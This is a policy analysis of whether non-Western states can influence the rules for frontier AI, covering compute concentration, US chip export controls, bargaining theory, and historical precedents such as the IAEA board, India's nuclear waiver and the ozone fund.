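# Whether Non-Western National AI Strategies Can Shape the Rules for Frontier AI

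## What rules govern frontier AI, and which states are outside the room?

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. These models can do many kinds of task, from writing software to answering medical questions, and other companies build products on them. A small number of firms, mostly American and Chinese, develop the most capable ones. These firms depend on computing hardware that few states have in quantity, so the rules for that hardware matter at least as much as the rules for the models.

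### Why the chips matter

A model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called weights. To train it, developers feed it text, measure how wrong its predictions are, and adjust every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. They repeat this over trillions of words. Each step is simple arithmetic, but there is an enormous amount of it. Because the work can be divided efficiently among processors running at the same time, developers link specialised chips into huge clusters. A training run that keeps 100,000 chips busy for three months would take a single chip 25,000 years. In the field, "compute" means both this processing power and the chips and data centres that supply it.

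The chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and demand still exceeds supply, according to *Topic Overview* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI. The chips also age quickly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of more than 500 clusters, found that the performance of the leading ones grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, while their cost and power needs doubled annually, according to Human Progress's summary. At that rate, a cluster that leads the world today will have about a sixteenth of the leader's performance in three years. A state that wants to keep up therefore has to keep buying chips, and whoever controls the supply can decide with each generation whether to sell to it.

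Software and data are much harder to restrict than chips, because anyone with a copy can easily make another. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and a government cannot recall them afterwards. But *Who Writes AI's Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?*, an article from the South African Institute of International Affairs (SAIIA), points out that a downloaded model still runs on someone else's chips. Chips are physical objects that cross borders and leave customs records, and few companies handle them, with firms in Taiwan packaging nearly all the advanced ones.

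Chip exports are still not easy to control. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025 (the H100 is an Nvidia chip used as a common unit of computing power). The median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's total compute. Epoch AI produced the range using two methods, tracking chips diverted from legitimate supply chains and examining the resale market inside China. The two results overlap substantially, but both rest on incomplete evidence.

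### Three layers of rules

Hardware controls determine who may buy, host, rent or use advanced chips. The United States writes most of them, through the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and China has begun to write counter-rules. The American controls also cover remote use abroad. On 16 November 2026, according to BIS's *News and Updates*, the bureau issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips, to stop buyers from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. The US Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

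Rules on what companies must test, disclose or register when they develop AI models come mainly from the European Union and China. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some practices, regulates high-risk systems and sets requirements for general-purpose models. China has issued narrower regulations on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI, which combine advance registration with content obligations and later penalties. In the United States, President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on safety testing in January 2025. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a study from Fudan University in Shanghai, argues that the United States influences developing countries mainly through cloud platforms, chip supply and technical standards.

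Many more countries have helped write international AI principles and set up international institutions, but these have much less force. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, adopted AI principles in 2019, and UNESCO adopted an ethics recommendation in 2021. The UN General Assembly passed two resolutions on AI and development in 2024, then agreed in 2025 to create a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue. In 2026 more than 80 countries endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, and 29 founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. SAIIA says of these newer efforts that "none has added a chip fabricator or a megawatt".

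The more binding the rules, the fewer states generally have a say in them. Cai and Guan observe that developing countries have the most voice on platforms with high legitimacy and weak binding power, and the least in technical standards bodies, export-control arrangements and bilateral technology deals. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) finds that even voluntary frameworks, such as the principles of the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, gained momentum without most countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania. Nearly every state, including much of the West, is excluded from rule-making on hardware.

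SAIIA concludes from this that authority follows ownership, so states that rent their machines will take their rules from the owners. The EU complicates that view because it has little AI compute by American standards, yet foreign developers who want its customers have to reckon with its law. Ownership is probably the surest source of authority over hardware, but control over market access can also provide authority over AI.

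### Where the compute is

The best current estimate, from Epoch AI, uses customs records and data on domestic chip production. It estimates that since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for the rest of the world, including Europe, Japan, Korea, India, the Gulf, Africa and Latin America. The American lead is growing. The Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) says the US share of newly acquired compute reached 78% in the first half of 2026. China's share is larger, about 18%, when measured by number of chips, because many of its chips are less powerful.

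Two older figures appear often in this debate, and SAIIA uses both. One is that the United States has about three quarters of the high-performance computing that trains advanced AI. It comes from Epoch AI, whose May 2025 data gave the United States roughly that share of the performance of the world's AI clusters and China 15%. The dataset covered only 10–20% of the global total, though *Trends in AI Supercomputers* judges the overall distribution broadly representative. The Federal Reserve (2026), which reused the data, cautions that the Chinese numbers are lower bounds. Still, the customs-based estimate uses a different method and gives a similar result, so this figure is fairly reliable.

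The other figure, from Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* (2025), is less reliable. It puts the United States and China's combined share of the world's data centre capacity at 86%. According to THE Journal's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026), Microsoft cites International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates of 53.7 gigawatts for the United States and 31.9 for China, or 85.6 in total. But Electronics360's *Tracking data center capacity growth* (2025) gives the IEA's world total for 2025 as 114 gigawatts, which would make the two countries' share 75%. Microsoft may have used a smaller total from an earlier year, or someone may have read 85.6 gigawatts as a percentage. "About three quarters" is the safer figure, and it covers all data centres, including those that run ordinary websites and company records.

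Developing economies other than China have half the world's internet users but less than 10% of its data centre capacity, according to an IEA passage that Bond's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reproduces.

Location also differs from ownership, since a data centre can be in one country, under its data protection law, and belong to an American company. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. In the count published with Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese customers owned just over 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips, excluding smuggled chips. "Sovereign AI" projects, Nvidia's term for compute that foreign governments support in their own national interest, made up about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but companies rather than states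 appear to own most of them, according to Epoch AI.

### What "non-Western" covers

Non-Western states, in the geographical sense, are those outside Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand, whatever their wealth, alliances or type of government. They include China, the main rival of the United States; Japan and South Korea, which are US allies; and India, which is neither a rival nor an ally. Microsoft counts seven countries with a model among the world's top 200, and three of them (China, South Korea and Israel) are non-Western. Rwanda, where Cai and Guan count three data centres, is also non-Western.

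Other labels group countries differently. Okolo and Raji base "Global Majority" on economic marginalisation and race, which would exclude Japan. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) uses "middle powers" for states below the superpower level, a group that includes both South Korea and the United Kingdom. A country's political economy, meaning how it divides ownership, finance and control of industry between the state and private firms, often explains its strategy better than any of these labels.

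In China, companies build the models and own much of the compute, while the state steers them with targets, finance and regulation. Epoch AI's count of "Chinese" chips covers those sold to companies based in China, not chips the government owns. The industry ministry is aiming for 9,800 exaflops of AI computing capacity by 2030, with $532 billion of planned investment over five years, according to the trade-site report *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026). (An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second.) Private AI investment in China was only $12.4 billion in 2025, against $285.9 billion in the United States, but comparing private investment alone understates China's spending because the state directs so much of the capital. China is weakest in hardware, where Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, to produce less than 4% as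 much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

Gulf governments are themselves investors in AI. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, launched a company called HUMAIN in May 2025 to work on everything from data centres to applications. The United Arab Emirates appointed a minister for AI in 2017 and has put capital and energy into becoming a regional computing hub. Energy revenue and centralised decision-making let both states move fast. But they cannot yet make the chips or, for the most part, the leading models, so they are buying into a supply chain that others control.

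India subsidises access to compute. The IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024 with about $1.25 billion over five years, has deployed more than 38,000 graphics processors as affordable shared compute, and it also pays for datasets, training and startups. Epoch AI's count of chip sales, published in January 2026, put world capacity above 15 million H100-equivalents (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, 2026). Even if every Indian processor matched an H100, the scheme would hold about 0.25% of that. It makes more sense as a way to get AI into public services and small firms than as an attempt to reach the frontier, and Cai and Guan interpret it the same way.

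Japan and South Korea work through alliances between government and large private manufacturers, many of which supply the chip industry. Japan now has only a marginal share of the world's AI clusters, so its influence lies further up the supply chain. Liu gives the example of Japan's 2019 restrictions on exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea, which responded by fostering domestic producers. A supplier of an obscure material could put pressure on a much larger industry, but doing so gave the customer a reason to depend on it less. The dispute also shows that two American allies with similar economies need not act as a bloc.

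### The Fudan typology

Cai Cuihong and Guan Hang have made the most systematic attempt in this literature to classify developing countries' AI strategies. They rate each country's capability (infrastructure, research, capital, skills and institutions) as weak, medium or medium-high, then identify the priorities in its strategy, budget and partnerships. Combining capability and priorities gives four types.

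| Type | Capability | What the strategy does | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development-first | Low to medium | Treats AI as a tool for farming, health and education | Nigeria, Kenya, Rwanda |
| Rule-balancing | Medium | Uses non-binding regional guidelines to stay flexible between outside rulebooks | Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia |
| Sovereignty-shaping | Medium-high | Builds national compute and promotes its own account of AI governance | India, Brazil, UAE, Saudi Arabia |
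| External-embedding | Weak | Adapts templates from the EU, UNESCO or regional bodies | Fiji, Costa Rica, Cambodia |

The scheme usefully separates states that the term "Global South" lumps together. Cai and Guan also split the sovereignty-shaping group, since India and Brazil mostly seek influence over agendas and rules, while the UAE and Saudi Arabia want infrastructure and industrial control.

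The study has many gaps, some of which it acknowledges. It covers about 22 countries and regions out of more than 150 economies, mixes data from different years, and relies partly on estimates. It has no "high capability" tier, on the grounds that virtually no state in the group comes near the United States or China in all areas. Japan and South Korea fall outside the category. China appears alongside the United States and the EU as a supplier of rules and technology, and is not itself classified. The study's origin also matters, because a Shanghai university issued it for China's World AI Conference, in the same month and city in which WAICO began. Its account of Beijing's initiatives is warm, although it uses Cambodia, where Chinese and Japanese firms drive the AI market, to illustrate the danger of dependence on outside suppliers.

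Some of the measurements are questionable too. Cai and Guan count data centres rather than their capacity, which puts China (369) behind Germany and the United Kingdom (about 500 each), although the IEA ranks China second in the world by installed capacity. The tiers also do not always follow the indicators. Malaysia, a "medium" country, ranks 38th for government AI readiness and has 115 data centres. Mexico ranks 77th, has 65 data centres and has passed none of more than 60 AI bills, yet it is in the "medium-high" sovereignty-shaping group. South Africa is also in that group, on selected issues, though its government withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026 after at least six of the 67 academic references turned out to be fabricated. "Sovereignty-shaping" seems to describe what a government is trying to do, not whether it has changed any rule for frontier AI.

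## What lets a state change a rule instead of adopting it?

A state has shaped a rule only if the rule would have been different without the state's efforts, whether it binds other states or just that one. Such influence is hard to show because rules change for many reasons. Suppose a Gulf state asks Washington to raise a limit on chip exports, and Washington does so six months later. But American chipmakers, who wanted the sales, may have asked for the same thing.

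### A scale of influence

It helps to separate six outcomes, which run roughly from least influence to most.

| Outcome | What the state achieves | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Adopting | It copies or obeys a rule as others wrote it | Matching texts, or a record of compliance |
| Adapting at home | It changes the domestic version, while the original stays as it was | A comparison of the two texts and of how officials enforce them |
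| Winning an exemption | It gets easier terms than the general rule allows | The terms before and after, and what similar states got without bargaining |
| Blocking | Rule-makers drop or delay a rule | A real draft, an objection that came before the retreat, and no substitute rule elsewhere |
| Co-writing | Its proposals enter a rule that binds others | Dated drafts in which the wording appears after the state proposed it |
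| Originating | It writes a rule first and others then comply | The earliest text, and foreign firms or governments changing what they do |

The order is only a rough guide, because blocking a rule about who may buy chips could matter far more than co-writing a paragraph on ethics. A rule's reach also matters. In 1986 a Japanese product safety association set design specifications for skis that no foreign manufacturer met, supposedly because Japanese snow was different (Büthe and Mattli, 2010, *Standards for global markets*). Japan originated that rule, but it put pressure only on foreign firms that wanted to sell skis in Japan.

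Adapting a foreign norm at home can matter a great deal to the people who live under the result. Acharya's *How Ideas Spread* calls this norm localisation, in which local actors rework a foreign norm until it fits the beliefs they already hold. The original does not change, so a government that rewrites an EU template for its own courts has had no effect on the EU.

Drafts and dates are usually the easiest evidence to interpret. If a phrase first appears in the third draft of a treaty, and one delegation proposed it after the second, that delegation can reasonably claim credit for it. But dates cannot rule out a common cause, such as lobbying by chipmakers. Comparing similar states is probably the best check. If states that never bargained got the same terms, bargaining is unlikely to be the reason. Influence is also easier to document for UN texts than for export controls, which are more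 binding, because UN drafts circulate among nearly 200 delegations while drafts of export controls often stay inside one government.

A signature is weak evidence that a state shaped an agreement, since a state that signs on the last day appears on the same list as the state that wrote the first draft. The agreement may also require very little. According to a reply to his work in Cato Unbound's *Globalization and Global Governance* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Drezner argues that many international regimes contain "sham standards", which are too loose to have any real effect. AI agreements may have the same weakness. In *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Natorski (2025) describes the international commitments as soft law, which is not legally binding, and finds that the texts repeatedly pair the opportunities of AI with its risks. A government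 can endorse that pairing without changing what it does.

Hosting a summit gives a government some control over the invitations and the agenda, and therefore over the process. Showing that the host also affected the outcome would require finding a provision that it wanted, that others resisted, and that someone later obeyed. Attending regularly is easier than securing such a provision, yet Natorski notes that only a few states take an active and continuous part in the main international work on AI governance.

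### Market size and the power to go it alone

Drezner's own theory gives small states little influence over global rules. In an essay for Cato Unbound (2007), he argues that the governments with large domestic markets, which at the time meant the United States and the European Union, write the rules that others follow. Whether those two agree depends on adjustment costs, meaning what their industries and citizens would lose if existing rules changed. Drezner expects effective global rules if they agree, and he thinks nobody else can supply them if they don't. When they disagreed over genetically modified crops, each kept its own rules and the rest of the world divided between the two.

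Small states can obstruct an organisation in which every country has a vote, but Drezner argues that the large powers then go elsewhere. When the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, threatened to complicate internet governance, they set up a private body, ICANN, to do the job. In 2001, developing countries won agreement from World Trade Organization (WTO) members in Doha that patent rules should leave room for public health. Drezner treats this as a possible exception to his theory, but argues that the victory faded because the United States signed bilateral trade deals with stricter patent provisions. Whether or not he is right about medicines, the case is a good reason to check whether a concession still holds some years after a state wins it.

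If China now counts as a great power in Drezner's sense, a state without frontier developers would have to choose between American and Chinese rules where the two countries disagree, and accept joint rules where they agree. But the theory doesn't fit chip controls well, because it attributes great powers' influence to others wanting to sell to them, while US power over compute comes mostly from what others want to buy.

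The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects nearly the opposite of what Drezner expects. It argues that any restored or new international order, if one emerges, will come from cooperation among middle powers, from regional institutions, or from networks of officials, companies and non-governmental organisations. This forecast is about world order in general, and cooperating middle powers would still need a chip supplier.

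Membership of an agreement can also be misleading, because a state may join even when the agreement makes it worse off. Lloyd Gruber argues this in *Ruling the World* (2000), using European monetary union and the North American Free Trade Agreement as his main cases. Many scholars have assumed instead that international institutions must benefit all their members, since the losers would otherwise stay out. Gruber responds that the winners have "go-it-alone power", meaning that many of them would still benefit if the losers stayed out. Once the winners go ahead, the old situation is no longer available to anyone. A state that valued the old situation at 6 might now have to choose between 4 as a member and 2 as an outsider. It will join, and its choice will look voluntary, even though the new arrangement has made it worse off. The United States can restrict chip exports without the consent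 of most buyers, so a buyer that accepts American terms may be in this position.

States that would all gain from a common rule can still disagree about what it should be. In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), Krasner examines such disagreements over broadcasting, telecommunications, the radio spectrum and remote sensing by satellite. He argues that the states involved disagreed over points on the "Pareto frontier", the set of agreements where no party can do better unless another does worse. In his account, relative power decided how the gains were divided.

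In Krasner's cases, states created a regime for the radio spectrum but not for remote sensing. No state could manage the spectrum alone, because two transmitters on the same frequency interfere with each other. In remote sensing, power was lopsided, states disagreed on basic principles, and countries with satellites could photograph others without their consent. Frontier AI looks more like remote sensing. A country without advanced chips can't do much to disrupt another country's training run, so its consent matters little, although a country that hosts data centres or sits on a smuggling route has more leverage.

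### Chokepoints

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, explain how a state can come to control something that everyone else needs. Businesses looking for efficiency converge on a few hubs, without anyone having to plan these as weapons. Each newcomer gains by joining the hub that others already use, so the hub grows, and leaving it becomes hard unless many users leave together. SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use for international payments, grew from serving about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016.

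A state with legal authority over a hub can collect the information that flows through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, the chokepoint effect. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) describes the result as a bargaining advantage that comes from a position in a network. Unlike the power of a large market, this advantage could in principle belong to a small country, if the right factory or exchange were on its territory.

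A state with a hub on its territory also needs the agencies and laws to use it. SWIFT has its headquarters near Brussels, but the EU has no equivalent of the US Treasury's sanctions office. It has controlled SWIFT only when its members, prodded by the United States, agreed unanimously on formal sanctions. On the internet, the United States could compel American companies to hand over data, but it lacked the domestic institutions to make them cut off other countries. In chips, it has both the suppliers and an agency that can block exports, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau.

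A state that controls no hub cannot coerce others in this way, though Farrell and Newman allow that it might still disrupt them. If several states share control of the hubs, they may have to coordinate, so a state that makes an indispensable part should have more say than one that only buys the finished product. The theory also has limits that favour weaker states, since some markets, such as oil, have too many suppliers to offer a single point of control. States that fear coercion also look for ways around it. Farrell and Newman think the American decision to cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, in 2018 pushed Beijing to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. They expect faster change if American allies defect, because allies are the most likely to control important hubs or be able to build new ones.

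Farrell and Newman tested the theory only on finance and the internet, and they call the test a "plausibility probe". The advanced chip industry fits their description of a hub network well, perhaps better than the internet does. Their work is less useful for predicting what a target will get for cooperating, because they explain who can coerce whom but say much less about the bargain that follows.

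### Standards and regional norms

Technical standards offer states without frontier developers a better chance, at least in principle. Two private organisations, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), produce 80–85% of international product standards. Compliance is voluntary until a government writes a standard into law. Büthe and Mattli explain that the WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade obliges members to base regulations that affect market access on international standards whenever possible. A standard that engineers negotiate in committee can therefore bind firms in a country that sent nobody to the meetings.

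Büthe and Mattli argue that a country's influence on these texts comes from learning the agenda early and presenting a single position, rather than from economic power. Both depend on how well the country's own standards bodies fit with the international ones. They summarise their evidence, from more than 200 interviews and surveys of over 2,000 firms, in The Regulatory Review's *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011). European interests tend to win in product standards and American interests in private financial regulation. Market size alone is a poor explanation for this difference, because the American market was just as large in both fields.

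However, the comparison is mainly between rich economies with many manufacturers. Most participants in the drafting committees come from firms that make a product or buy it as a component. A state without frontier developers would have to find experts in universities, regulators and companies that use AI, then pay for them to attend for years. Such a state might well influence how the world tests or audits models. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, expects South Korea, Singapore and India to gain influence partly through this kind of certification. That influence would not extend to export licensing, because ISO committees don't decide who gets chips.

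Weaker states also write rules for themselves. Acharya's *Norm Subsidiarity and Regional Orders* uses the term "norm subsidiarity" for local actors creating rules to protect their autonomy from domination, neglect or abuse by more powerful actors. His main case is the campaign by India's Jawaharlal Nehru and other leaders against Cold War alliances at the 1955 Bandung conference. On this theory, a state without frontier developers can create its own rules, most likely with its neighbours, even when it has no influence on Washington's or Beijing's. *Alternate Norms*, which builds partly on the same idea, goes further and predicts that regional powers will create parallel norms and institutions that compete with the liberal ones.

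A regional norm against exclusive supply deals, for example, could limit what the great powers can ask of countries in the region. Companies that build frontier models would comply only if they wanted something in the region badly enough. Acharya's theory explains why states would write such rules, but it is less useful for predicting whether outsiders will follow them.

### A simple bargaining model

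Most of these theories depend on what each side would do without an agreement. Voeten (2001), in *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action*, analyzes this for a superpower facing other states with vetoes. If the superpower has an outside option, meaning it can act alone or with an ally, it can get agreements that the others would otherwise have vetoed, though these usually fall short of what it wants most. The same reasoning should apply to weaker states that have an outside option.

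The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers in arbitrary units. Access to advanced chips is worth A to a state, and complying with the conditions attached to it reduces that value by k. If the state refuses, it gets its outside option, worth O, which might be older chips, a rival's chips or its own. Its threat to refuse is credible only if A − k is less than O.

Suppose A is 10 and k is 3, so that complying is worth 7 to the state. If O is 5, the state is a rule-taker even if it objects strongly, because it would lose 2 by walking away. If O is 8, its refusal is credible, and k must fall to 2 or less to keep it in. The rule-makers decide whether k falls. If the state's participation is worth 4 to them and the concession alone leaves them 2 worse off, they concede and gain 2 overall. If its participation were worth only 1, they would let the state leave.

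Building an outside option may bring a poor return. With O at 5, the state complies and ends up with 7. With O at 8, if the rule-makers concede only the minimum, they cut k to 2 and the state ends up with 8. Raising its outside option by 3 has gained the state only 1. Unless the alternative is useful in itself, a state that spent more than 1 on it has lost money. To get more, it would have to win part of the rule-makers' remaining gain of 2, which is the kind of contest Krasner describes.

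The rule-makers can also weaken the outside option. If they persuade a rival supplier to stop selling, and O drops from 8 to 6, the threat disappears and they concede nothing. The American rule on remote access to chips helps do this by closing off data centres in third countries.

Precedent also makes rule-makers less willing to concede. Suppose they would have to offer the same concession to three states, only one of which would otherwise leave. Their loss rises from 2 to 6 while their gain stays at 4, so they refuse. Quietly exempting only that state would still mean a loss of 2. Exemptions should therefore be more common than changes to the general rule, and states that win them should come under pressure to keep the terms private.

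In practice the rule-makers do not know O, so a state can bluff. With the same numbers, they should concede if they think the chance that the state will really leave is above one half, since conceding loses them 2 for certain and refusing loses them 4 if the state leaves. They are likely to misjudge that chance, and may put it too high or too low. Voeten finds that doubt about a superpower's outside option can lead to unilateral action under some conditions.

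The model leaves out a lot, including the possibility that a state accepts the conditions and then enforces them loosely. This may be the most attractive choice for a government that cannot realistically refuse, and it is one reason rule-makers care about verification.

### Conditions to test

The theories and the model suggest five conditions that could help a state change a rule.

1. A credible alternative. The state must be able to get enough elsewhere for its refusal to be believable. A plan to make chips in ten years' time adds little to its leverage now, especially when the leading clusters improve so quickly.

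2. Something the rule-makers need. This could be a component, electricity, capital, a large market or help against smuggling. If states with nothing of the kind win the same concessions, the condition is probably wrong.

3. The technical capacity to draft and verify. A delegation that cannot propose workable wording has to react to someone else's. A government that can check what a data centre is running also has an assurance to offer, which may be worth more to the rule-makers than another signature.

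4. A formal seat or veto. In the committee model of *Voting and vetoing* (1996), members without a veto get nothing from the committee's decisions. Real committees are less stark than that, and a veto loses much of its value if the powerful can move the decision to another forum, as Drezner says they do.

5. Timing, before the rule hardens. ISO and IEC procedures reward countries that get involved early, according to *The Politics of Nuts and Bolts—and Nanotechnology*, and Farrell and Newman's hubs become harder to displace as they grow. Export controls may harden less than standards do, because one agency can rewrite them within months. That gives other states more chances to influence them, and also makes whatever they win easier to take back.

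In the bargaining model, a state needs both a credible alternative and something the rule-makers want in order to change a rule, and expertise can't replace either. In Büthe and Mattli's theory, a state can have influence without threatening to leave. If a state that clearly could not leave changed a rule for frontier AI through good drafting and early attendance, that would be strong evidence for their view.

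## Did outsiders change earlier regimes for dangerous technology?

India came close to changing such a regime in 1956, when governments were founding the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It had no nuclear power stations and little that the great powers needed, yet it proposed much of the formula for the agency's governing board. Outsiders later won money and a share of control under the ozone treaty, where they could back their demands with a threat. In nuclear trade, India won only an exemption, and in seabed mining, developing states won treaty terms that they couldn't preserve.

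### Seats on the nuclear agency's board

President Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1953 to spread civilian nuclear technology and use inspections, called safeguards, to check that nobody diverted material to weapons. The United States negotiated a first draft of the agency's statute with seven other states, showed it to the Soviet Union in July 1955 and sent it to 84 governments the next month, according to *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a study of the agency's archives.

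The draft gave 10 of the 16 board seats to the main contributors of nuclear material and technical help, and let all members elect the other six. Developing countries wanted more elected seats and fairer regional representation. Burma warned of a "monopoly", and India's delegate predicted "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" before it.

Twelve states, including India, revised the draft in Washington in early 1956. India was the first to propose dividing the world into eight regions, and the final text kept India's list of regions, changing two names. Five seats would go to the states most advanced in nuclear technology, and one would go to the most advanced state in each region not represented by those five. India was the most advanced state in South Asia, so it got a seat without needing to be elected. The board grew to 23 members, 10 of them elected, which raised the elected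 share only from 38% to 43%.

The drafts and their dates suggest that outsiders helped write the statute. It is less clear why the other countries agreed. The regional plan took no seats from the great powers. The Soviet Union, which did not want the United States to dominate civilian nuclear technology, was also siding with India over safeguards. Uranium producers had more obvious leverage. Belgium, which mined uranium in its Congo colony, argued that without producers "there would be no Agency". The statute reserved two seats for a group of four named producers: Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Portugal.

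India also objected to strict safeguards, and the final statute partly met its objections. The agency inspects projects that it assists or that states ask it to inspect. A state with such a project may keep the plutonium its reactors produce, under continuing inspection, for use in research or in reactors it specifies, but the agency can require the state to deposit any excess with it. In return for a board seat and access to nuclear help, India accepted inspections in principle and a board on which member states did not elect the majority.

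States outside the Washington group did worse. At the full conference in autumn 1956, members voted down Liberia's plan for separate African and Middle Eastern regions. They also failed to adopt a proposal from Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Syria to guarantee the combined region two elected seats. In 1961 the members agreed to expand the board and give the region three elected seats, but the same conference again elected no African country. Britain suggested that two African states take part without a vote, which critics called "second-class membership", and Ghana and Tunisia accepted. The expansion took effect in 1963. Members adopted a further reform of the board in 1999, but it is still not in force.

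### India's nuclear waiver

In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The test prompted seven supplier states, including the United States, the Soviet Union and Japan, to begin meeting in London. They published common export guidelines in 1978 and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). India had no part in writing the guidelines. From 1992 the group required most buyers to put all their nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards, which India could not do without giving up its weapons programme.

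India wanted to import uranium and reactors without giving up its nuclear weapons. It had a large energy market to offer, and the United States wanted it as a strategic partner. The two governments announced an understanding in July 2005, which the IAEA (2008) cited when it presented a safeguards agreement covering only India's civilian facilities. The United States then drafted a waiver and took it to the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). Much of India's leverage came from this support, since the United States was the group's strongest member. The NSG adopted the waiver by consensus on 6 September 2008, according to its *NSG Public Statement* (2008). The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, a disarmament group, called the waiver a violation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accused Washington of putting "strong-arm pressure" on six governments that had opposed the deal.

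The waiver lets suppliers sell listed nuclear goods to India for civilian facilities under IAEA safeguards. In exchange, India committed itself to:

- separate its civilian facilities from its military ones and accept safeguards on the civilian ones
- negotiate an additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider powers
- continue its voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests
- set up national export controls and match its control lists and guidelines to the group's, as the text in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *India NSG Exemption* (2008) records.

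Some of these commitments required little of India. The Arms Control Association considered the additional protocol "largely symbolic", because India would go on producing weapons material outside inspection. The promise on export controls was more unusual, because India agreed to follow lists that a group it did not belong to would keep revising. It did so to escape the rule restricting its own imports.

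The two sides also read the text differently. India's foreign minister, Mukherjee (2008), announced a "clean waiver". The document does not refer directly to future tests (Rediff, *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document*, 2008), but it bases the policy on India's "commitments and actions", and several members took this to mean that trade would stop if India tested again. By 2011 there was also a dispute over enrichment and reprocessing, the two technologies that can produce bomb material. Indian officials told The Hindu that the waiver allowed members to sell these to India. After the group tightened its rules on such sales, India's government told parliament that it expected members to honour the 2008 terms, according to domain-b's *India expects NSG members to abide by 2008 clean waiver* (2011).

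The waiver that the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) gave India shaped the rules only in a narrow sense. The terms that bound India changed, and almost certainly would not have changed without its efforts, but the general guidelines stayed the same. Pakistan, which also has nuclear weapons and is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, sought similar treatment and did not get it. India would have changed the rule for others too if the group had written criteria that any state outside the treaty could meet. The waiver is more accurately called an exception, which one large state obtained through its market, its promises and American support. When India applied to join the NSG in 2016, which would have given it a say in the rules themselves, China objected.

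### Ozone: the threat of ordinary growth

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once the standard coolant in refrigerators, and they destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet radiation. Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, industrial countries agreed to halve their production and use. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply, provided their use stayed below 0.3 kilograms per person a year. From 1990, parties also had to ban CFC imports from countries outside the treaty.

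India and China, the two largest developing countries, stayed out of the Montreal Protocol at first. India's delegate later said that the original text discriminated against developing countries. China's ministries disagreed about joining, according to interviews with officials in *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Zhao and Ortolano, 2003). The chemical ministry feared that imported substitutes would ruin new factories, and the planners thought the country lacked the money and technology to switch. The ministry responsible for refrigerators wanted to join because treaty members would otherwise stop buying Chinese ones. The ministries eventually agreed that China would not sign until the treaty guaranteed aid.

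China and India had little leverage from their existing production of ozone-depleting chemicals. The UN Environment Programme's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) includes a speech in which the programme's head said that parties to the treaty already accounted for more than 90% of production and consumption. But China and India had about two billion people between them. At the treaty's ceiling for developing countries of 0.3 kilograms per person, they would have used 600,000 tonnes a year. That is about two thirds of world production in the early 1970s, which *Why the Montreal Protocol is not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2010) puts at nearly 2 billion pounds. Buying refrigerators alone could have led the two countries to undo much of the industrial countries' reductions.

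The threat was also believable because CFC plants were easy to build. A few multinational companies held the early patents on some of the chemicals, but producers in developing countries soon expanded and improved their technology, according to C2ES (2015), an American climate policy organisation. By 1996, China was the world's largest producer of ozone-depleting substances. Much of the rise in its share came from industrial countries closing their plants, but its own demand was also growing quickly.

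China proposed an international fund at the first meeting of the parties in Helsinki in 1989 and lobbied for it with India. (Zhao and Ortolano's source for the proposal is a book by China's environment agency, which had reason to stress China's role.) The United States then shifted its position on funding, which seemed to remove a key obstacle, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Conferees Optimistic About New Ozone-Layer Controls* (1990). In London in June 1990, the parties created a Multilateral Fund to pay the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance, meaning the extra cost to developing countries of switching.

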